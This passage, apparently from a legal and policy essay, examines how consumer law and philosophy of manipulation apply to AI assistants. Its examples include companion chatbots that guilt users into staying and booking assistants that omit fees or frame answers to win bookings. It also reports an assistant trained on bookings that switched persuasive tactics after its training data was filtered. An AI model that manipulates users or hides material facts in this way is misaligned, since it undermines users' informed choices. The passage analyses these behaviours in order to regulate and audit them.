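| Offer of one more picture | Probably lawful | Only with significant harm, and the technique is doubtful | Depends on how courts read the general wording |
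| Ignoring the goodbye | Possibly aggressive if it persists | Only with significant harm | Depends on how courts read the general wording |

A single manipulative farewell is therefore probably not a banned AI practice, and only some farewells are likely to count as aggressive practices. A company would be in a weaker position if it measured how many extra minutes each reply produces and kept a guilt-inducing one because it holds users longer. Such a test would help an authority establish the effect on behaviour that the CJEU requires, and would make it hard for the company to call the manipulation incidental.

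### American laws on companion chatbots

Some American states have written rules for AI companions. Washington's House Bill 2225, passed in 2026 and due to take effect in January 2027, comes closest to prohibiting the companions' farewell messages that De Freitas and colleagues recorded. It requires operators to take reasonable measures, when a user is a minor, to prevent "manipulative engagement techniques" that create or prolong an emotional relationship. These include simulating loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to end a conversation.

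Like a total-price rule, this rule does not require the state to prove that the reply misled the child, caused a transactional decision or did significant harm. A violation counts as a breach of Washington's Consumer Protection Act, which both the attorney general and private individuals can enforce. But the law protects only people under 18 from these techniques, so an adult who gets the same reply would have to rely on general consumer law.

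Most of the earlier laws focus on disclosure and safety. New York requires operators of AI companions to remind users regularly that the companion is not human, and to have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has similar requirements and adds reminders for minors to take a break at least every three hours. People harmed can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. An early draft also required operators to take steps against unpredictable rewards that encourage people to keep using a companion, but legislators removed this provision.

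Reminding users that an AI companion is a machine does little to reduce the guilt they feel about leaving. Participants in the farewell experiments knew they were talking to software, and the manipulative replies still kept them in the conversation. A reminder to take a break at least encourages users to leave, although a minute later the companion could answer their goodbye with a plea to stay.

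Attorneys general have also begun to use general consumer law. In June 2025 Utah sued Snap, the company behind Snapchat, over addictive design features and the safety of its chatbot, My AI. In January 2026 Kentucky sued the developer of Character.AI under the state's Consumer Protection Act, among other laws. Kentucky alleges that the company presented its chatbots as harmless entertainment although they exposed children to sexual content and encouraged self-harm, isolation and psychological manipulation. These are allegations, and neither suit depends on farewells.

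Part of Kentucky's case is a conventional deception claim. If a company promises that a product is safe for children, a court can compare the promise with what the product does. The claim that a design is unfair because it manipulates children's emotions is more novel. Kentucky's statute defines "unfair" as "unconscionable", so the state must meet a demanding standard but need not satisfy the FTC's three-part test. Avoiding that test could help the state, because emotional harm alone does not ordinarily satisfy it. The suit concerns far more serious harm than a delayed goodbye, and a victory would not necessarily make guilt appeals to adults unlawful.

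### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to strengthen consumer protection online. The subjects of its public consultation, which ended in October 2025, included dark patterns, addictive design and personalisation that exploits people's vulnerabilities. The Commission's work programme scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so the Act can't yet be used against any chatbot.

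In a November 2025 resolution on protecting minors online, Parliament pressed for broad coverage, calling for action on addictive design and raising concerns about companion chatbots. Hinrichs and De Hert are unsure whether the Commission will move far beyond the present image of the average consumer, because the EU has recently turned towards deregulating digital markets.

For companion apps, adding one entry to the annex of practices that are always unfair could matter more than redefining the average consumer. The CJEU emphasised in Compass Banca that only legislators can add to this annex. If they added emotional appeals that obstruct a user's attempt to leave, an authority would no longer have to prove pressure or a changed decision each time. Legislators would have to word the entry carefully so that it didn't also ban polite goodbyes, such as a companion saying it enjoyed the conversation.

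## Applying the pricing tests to a conversation

A ban on guilt-inducing goodbyes would settle the law for only one kind of message. Authorities would still judge everything else an assistant writes by general tests that courts and agencies developed for advertisements, labels and price displays. The hotel that charges $180 plus a mandatory $45 resort fee is a good trial case because the law governing its website is already clear.

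### Three answers about one room

Suppose a traveller asks the booking company's assistant for a room by the sea on Saturday. The hotel across the street still charges $210 with everything included. The traveller can book from the chat, and the payment page shows the full $225. The assistant might recommend the first hotel with any of these answers:

- The no-fee answer: "The Seaview has a room on Saturday for $180. It's two minutes from the beach, and guests love the breakfast."
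- The late-fee answer: "The Seaview has a room on Saturday for $180. It's two minutes from the beach, and guests love the breakfast. A $45 resort fee also applies."
- The sunset answer: "The Seaview has a room on Saturday for $225, including a $45 resort fee. Picture yourself on the balcony as the sun goes down over the bay, with the whole evening ahead of you. Few views on this coast come close."

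The no-fee answer is as unlawful in a chat as on a web page. The main section of the American fees rule, the FTC's *Hidden fees prohibited*, bars businesses from offering, displaying or advertising a price for a hotel room without clearly disclosing the total. According to the FTC's staff guide, the rule covers travel agents and third-party platforms. Read literally, it might cover a general assistant that sells no rooms but repeats a price it found online. The no-fee answer would also break the British Act and, because a $210 room was available across the street, probably the European directive.

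The answer that mentions the fee late gives the traveller both numbers within a few seconds, but it breaks the American rule because it puts $180 first and never states $225. The company would have a better defence under the general deception test, since most people who read a three-sentence message will see the fee. Some will still misjudge the total, as many participants did in the 1998 experiment on split prices. A chat message usually has no large or small print, so prominence depends mostly on order and repetition. If the assistant speaks its answers, the listener can't look back at the first number, and the staff guide requires a spoken disclosure that ordinary consumers can easily hear and understand.

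The sunset answer satisfies the price rules. The FTC generally does not pursue puffery or subjective claims about things like appearance. It once made an exception for a seller who called a television antenna an "electronic miracle", because the phrase made the seller's other inflated claims more believable. The sunset answer would be false if the balcony faced a car park. If the view is real, neither deception nor unfairness is likely, because the traveller knows the total and can refuse. The praise also lacks the pressure that makes a practice aggressive under European law. The company does not have to mention the cheaper room across the street unless it has led people to expect a comparison.

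### Net impression over many messages

The 1983 statement on deception extends net impression to an entire "transaction or course of dealing", so a court can judge a whole conversation. But a chat depends partly on what the user asks, whereas most buyers on a website see the same pages in the same order. Two travellers might both receive the no-fee answer, after which one asks about extra charges and learns of the $45, while the other asks about parking and never learns of it.

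The company could argue that anyone could have learned about the fee by asking. That defence is weak because people have no reason to ask about a fee they don't suspect. The FTC also holds that a later correction does not necessarily cure a deceptive first contact.

An early disclosure can also fail if the assistant mentions the fee in its second message but then refers to "the $180 room" in the next six. The FTC recognizes that a company's other practices can distract people from a disclosure, and that accurate text may not correct a false headline because people may read only the headline. A conversation has no fixed headline, but the best candidates for one are the first price the traveller sees and the last one before booking.

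In its policy statement on advertisements that do not look like advertisements, the FTC (2016) also counts format towards an advertisement's net impression. If an assistant gives a traveller correct train times and then recommends a hotel in the same typeface and helpful tone, the traveller may reasonably trust both answers equally, even if the company rewards the assistant only for the booking.

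### When each answer has one reader

A deceptive practice must mislead a significant minority of reasonable consumers. This test assumes that many people see the same thing. If an assistant writes each answer for one person, no single answer has enough readers for a minority of them to be misled.

American law already adjusts for narrower audiences. In a land-sales case, the FTC judged oral and written statements by the understanding of the people who received them. In a case about a weight-loss product, it considered how the promise of not having to diet would appeal to people who regard dieting as "bitter medicine". Those buyers shared a trait that the seller knew in advance. A language model may instead respond to a different weakness in each user, one that nobody at the company has identified.

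One solution is to treat the assistant's pattern of answers as the practice, rather than any single answer. Suppose it states the total to 900 of every 1,000 travellers but gives the answer without the fee to 100 who seem to be in a hurry. If 60 of those 100 believe the room costs $180, the assistant has misled 6 percent of all travellers and 60 percent of the hurried ones. An authority that looks only at the average might not find a violation, but one that can show the assistant treated hurried travellers differently has a good argument for using the 60 percent figure.

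### Choices that are not purchases

The resort fee easily passes the materiality test because it can change which room a traveller books. The traveller doesn't have to prove that the room was bad, because the 1983 statement treats injury and materiality as the same thing.

The test is harder to apply when someone asks an assistant whether to forgive a brother. A one-sided answer may change what the person does, but that decision does not concern a product. The authority would have to connect the answer to the assistant itself, which is a product. If the company advertised impartial advice and the assistant was trained to agree with users, the false claim might affect whether people subscribe. The law would then protect the decision to subscribe, but not the decision about the brother.

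Questions about health and money fall between these cases. The FTC treats information as material if it significantly involves health or safety, so leaving out a medicine's side effects is easy to challenge if the assistant's answer promotes the medicine. The same omission in a general conversation about tiredness is less connected to any sale.

### An answer has no total

Anyone can check a price against the total, but an assistant asked for a room by the sea can't give a complete answer. It could mention the view, the nightclub next door, the age of the mattress and many other things, and it has to put one of them first.

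Robert Noggle argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) that a particular framing can be manipulative even when some framing is unavoidable. He is discussing nudges, which are subtle changes in how someone presents a choice. A surgeon, for example, must describe an operation's risk in some way, and patients are more likely to accept a 90 percent survival rate than a 10 percent fatality rate. Noggle compares this to a crowded subway car, where passengers cannot avoid bumping into each other, but that does not excuse one who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door. A company could defend its assistant's framing on the grounds that some framing is unavoidable, and Noggle's reply would apply there too.

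The comparison shows why a company cannot fully defend its framing by arguing that some framing is unavoidable, but it does not provide a benchmark. For a sponsored recommendation, an investigator can use the answer the model gives without the sponsor's instruction. For a model trained on bookings, the investigator can use the answer it gave before that training. Neither answer is neutral, but comparing either with the answer the user received isolates an influence that the company added.

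Another possible benchmark is an answer that gives all the material facts equal prominence, but someone has to decide which facts are material. The law identifies some, such as cost and safety, and guests' complaints could show whether the nightclub is material too. People will disagree about the rest, so a court should allow a range of acceptable answers and intervene only when the assistant's answer falls well outside it.

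### What philosophers mean by manipulation

The sunset answer is lawful, but it may still be manipulative. Philosophers disagree about what "manipulative" means, and their definitions give different results when applied to an assistant.

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on a person's decisions. It gives the example of someone who loves martinis but should not drink. If friends openly tempt this person with martinis, giving in is still the person's own choice. If other friends secretly arrange for the person to see articles about the calories in alcohol, that is manipulation, even if the articles are true and the person is glad not to have drunk. On this view, manipulation requires an intent to hide the influence, but not a false statement or a bad outcome.

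The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. This definition does not require secrecy. In an interview, the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), he demonstrated manipulation with an obvious guilt trip, joking that if readers disliked his book, he did not know how he would cope, with two children and two dogs. Susser and colleagues, by contrast, would say that a person who recognizes a guilt trip and gives in has acted on a bad reason but has not been manipulated.

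Each side has a reasonable objection to the other. Sunstein asks what has to be hidden for an influence to count as covert. A government that puts frightening pictures on cigarette packets does not explain the psychology behind them, yet few people would call the pictures covert. Susser and colleagues reply that people can roughly guess why the pictures are there. The influence would be hidden if the alcohol industry had secretly paid for the pictures to turn smokers into drinkers. That example closely matches an assistant with an undisclosed commission. Susser and colleagues object that Sunstein's word "sufficiently" depends on a judgement about how much reflection people are owed. Sunstein accepts that the word is open-ended and thinks it should be.

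Other accounts require neither secrecy nor a failure to reflect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three that are useful here:

- Manipulation can be pressure that falls short of coercion. A patient may take a drug only because the doctor will be upset otherwise, knowing perfectly well what is happening.
- Noggle's own early account concerns faulty mental states, including attention to something that matters less to the decision than other facts do.
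- Michael Klenk describes manipulation as careless influence, in which someone uses a method without regard to whether it reveals reasons for the other person to act.

The traveller's request matters because of Noggle's point about attention. Praise of the sunset suits someone who asked for a view but distracts someone who asked for the cheapest room. Klenk's account fits automated training best, because a company that rewards bookings may never have considered whether the wording that earns the reward gives guests a reason to book. But the account might also cover much ordinary advertising.

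### What deception law leaves out, and what it adds

The table compares the American deception test with three of these accounts.

| Case | Deception test | Hidden influence | Too little reflection | Carelessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A manager chooses the no-fee answer to raise sales | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An outdated price list causes the no-fee answer | Yes | No, because nobody intended it | Doubtful | Only if the company disregarded the risk |
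| Training on bookings produces the sunset answer | Probably not | Possibly, if the company hid its aim | Probably not, since the total is clear | Probably |
| A hotel's assistant openly makes a guest feel guilty about cancelling | Not if it says nothing false | No | Yes | Probably |

Most philosophers are trying to explain what a manipulator does wrong, but consumer law also covers the outdated price list, because a traveller who believes the room costs $180 needs protection whether the company was scheming or disorganized. The law can also act before anyone has been misled. Susser and colleagues recognize that proving successful manipulation requires evidence about the victim's mind, so they focus on practices that a reasonable person should expect to manipulate, which is close to the FTC's standard of "likely to mislead".

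The guilt trip shows what deception law leaves out. In *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025), Sunstein gives two reasons why manipulation is wrong: it fails to respect people's agency, and it displaces the choices of the people whose lives are at stake. A law that targets false beliefs and injury protects people's dignity only indirectly. In his 2015 article, Sunstein suggests that the law rarely regulates manipulation as such because manipulation takes so many forms and because societies value free markets and free expression. He finds the case for regulation stronger when the manipulator is more self-interested and bypasses deliberation more successfully.

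In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act's ban on "abusive" practices in consumer finance comes closer to the philosophers' concerns. *Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025) explains that a practice can be abusive if it takes unreasonable advantage of a consumer's reasonable reliance on a company to act in the consumer's interests. This test would suit an assistant that wins a borrower's trust and then recommends an expensive loan using only true statements, but it does not apply to hotel rooms.

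### Measuring the effect of an answer

A company or regulator can measure whether an answer changes decisions by randomly assigning users to either the assistant's usual answer or a balanced answer that gives the material facts equal prominence. Whoever runs the experiment should fix the list of facts in advance, keep the two answers similar in length and tone, and assign people by account so that nobody sees both versions. The analysis should include everyone assigned, even those who leave without buying.

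Suppose 1,000 users see each version, and 31 percent book after the assistant's usual answer but only 24 percent after the balanced one. These figures are invented. The gap is 7 percentage points, and its 95 percent margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.31 × 0.69 / 1,000 + 0.24 × 0.76 / 1,000) ≈ 0.039

The interval therefore runs from about 3 to 11 points. An interval calculated this way will contain the true gap in about 95 of 100 such experiments. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this result. With only 100 users per version, the margin would be about 12 points, and the same gap could easily be due to chance.

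If the usual answer put nobody off, 70 of its 310 buyers, or about 23 percent, would not have booked after reading the balanced one. Like StubHub's experiment on revealing fees late, this is strong evidence of materiality. It does not prove manipulation, because the balanced answer may simply be dull, or may exaggerate a drawback by giving a rare plumbing fault as much space as the price. The usual answer may also have told people about a view they really wanted.

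An answer could also be harmful without producing a gap. It might persuade 50 people to book a room that does not suit them and put off another 50 who would have enjoyed it, leaving the number of bookings unchanged. It might also lead people to pay for a more expensive room than they needed, which would not change the number of bookings either.

### What regret and informed buyers would add

The experiment is more informative if it continues after the booking. Suppose the company shows every buyer the balanced facts the next day and offers free cancellation. Then 62 of the 310 people who booked after the usual answer cancel, as do 12 of the 240 who booked after the balanced answer. This leaves 248 and 228 bookings, which shrinks the gap from 7 percentage points to 2, and the remaining difference could be chance. Most of the extra sales seem to have depended on what buyers did not know or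 had not considered.

Cancellations probably understate the problem. In the flight experiments, many people kept a more expensive ticket because they misjudged how long it would take to start over. Asking about regret would identify some of them. Sunstein says that people who have been manipulated commonly feel betrayed afterwards, and justifiably so. Researchers should therefore ask buyers both whether they liked the room and how they feel once they learn what the company rewarded. They should then compare the two groups, because something unrelated, such as a rainy weekend, can cause regret whichever answer the buyer received.

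A third group can test the balanced answer. Its members would see all the material facts, including the $210 room, and pass a short quiz before choosing. If 25 percent of them book, the balanced answer's 24 percent looks about right and the usual answer's 31 percent looks inflated. If 30 percent book, the usual answer has brought people closer to an informed choice, and the balanced answer probably discouraged too many people from booking. Even if two groups book at the same rate, different people could be making different mistakes, so the later cancellations matter too.

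Comparing users with an informed group does not show whether pressure changed their choices, because someone who gives in to a guilt trip may know every relevant fact. Researchers would have to remove the guilt trip from the answer and see who still stays or buys.

Some effects are also too dangerous to test this way. Akbulut and colleagues kept the stakes low in their study of Gemini 3 Pro because it would be unethical to inflict real harm on participants. A regulator can randomize hotel descriptions, but not advice that might lead people into unaffordable debt. Evidence of the "significant harm" that the European AI Act requires will usually have to come from complaints and records of past events.

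Even a good experiment does not settle the legal thresholds. Gillis and colleagues turned the elements of unfairness into measurable criteria for a simulated lending algorithm. They found that existing guidance gives too little help deciding what counts as substantial injury, which harms people can reasonably avoid, and how to weigh benefits against those harms. In the hotel example, a court could know that 50 extra people cancelled and still have to decide whether that is enough to meet the legal threshold.

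### Evidence from logs and simulated users

A conversation leaves better evidence than most sales pitches because a log records the exact words, their order and what the user asked. A court can use it to reconstruct the whole course of dealing. The user may also have a copy, which would help in a private lawsuit, and nearly every American state lets consumers sue under its own version of the FTC Act. A company could also use its logs to refund only the people who received the no-fee answer.

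A log does not show what the user believed, or what the assistant would have said without the training or instruction in dispute. For that, an investigator needs the model version, the system prompt and the data the assistant could see at the time, in order to run the question again. Because the model's answers vary, once is not enough. If an assistant leaves out the fee in 2 percent of its answers, an auditor has to ask 149 times for a 95 percent chance of seeing it happen:

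1 − 0.98¹⁴⁹ ≈ 0.95

Software can do the asking. In *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand (2026) built an agent that went through the steps for requesting one's own data under California's privacy law on the websites of data brokers, companies that trade in personal information. The agent looked for designs that obstructed the request. The researchers compared its findings with human judgements on 100 sites, then ran it on the rest of a set of 456.

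This auditing method would transfer well to conversations. For each suspected dark pattern, the agent first checks whether the design violates what a consumer could reasonably expect, then identifies how it causes harm, for example by hiding or contradicting information. It also has to save the web addresses and text that a person needs to check its conclusion. For the no-fee answer, the equivalent record would be the messages, the fee in the hotel's price list and where the total first appeared.

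The agent detected several kinds of obstruction well, but it had trouble judging which parts of a page stood out visually, sometimes guessed where to go next, and got stuck on security checks. Sun and colleagues conclude that such audits benefit from human oversight. A text conversation would avoid some of these difficulties. However, an assistant may change what it says depending on the user's mood, which a website's privacy page does not usually do. An auditor whose simulated users are all calm and careful would miss an assistant that leaves out the fee only for hurried users.

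Tests with simulated users also cannot show that real people change their minds. Akbulut and colleagues point out that successful manipulation requires a person as well as a model. It is practical to find suspicious patterns cheaply with simulated users first, and then test the most serious ones on people.

### Where disclosure stops working

The no-fee and late-fee answers can be fixed by stating $225 first. According to the FTC's staff guide, nothing else may contradict the disclosure, either. This requirement is especially useful in a chat, where an assistant could disclose the fee and then explain it away. For example, "There's a $45 fee, but you won't notice it on a trip like this" gives the required number but plays down its importance.

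No such sentence would fix the sunset answer. A notice that the assistant "may highlight attractive features" would be true, but it would not tell the traveller what the description had left out. Banning particular phrases would not help either, because further training on bookings could produce new ones with the same effect. The booking assistant that Williams and colleagues trained switched tactics in a similar way after they filtered its training data.

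An order aimed at results would be harder to evade. It could require the company to disclose that it rewards bookings, which is the kind of hidden objective the FTC's steering proposal concerns. It could also require regular comparisons between the assistant's answers and a balanced answer, or limit the share of confused customers, as Willis proposes. If the balanced version repeatedly produced fewer bookings and far fewer cancellations, the company would have to change what it rewards, for instance by counting a booking only if the guest keeps it after seeing the full facts. The assistant could still describe the sunset, as long as guests who knew about the nightclub and the $210 room still wanted to book.
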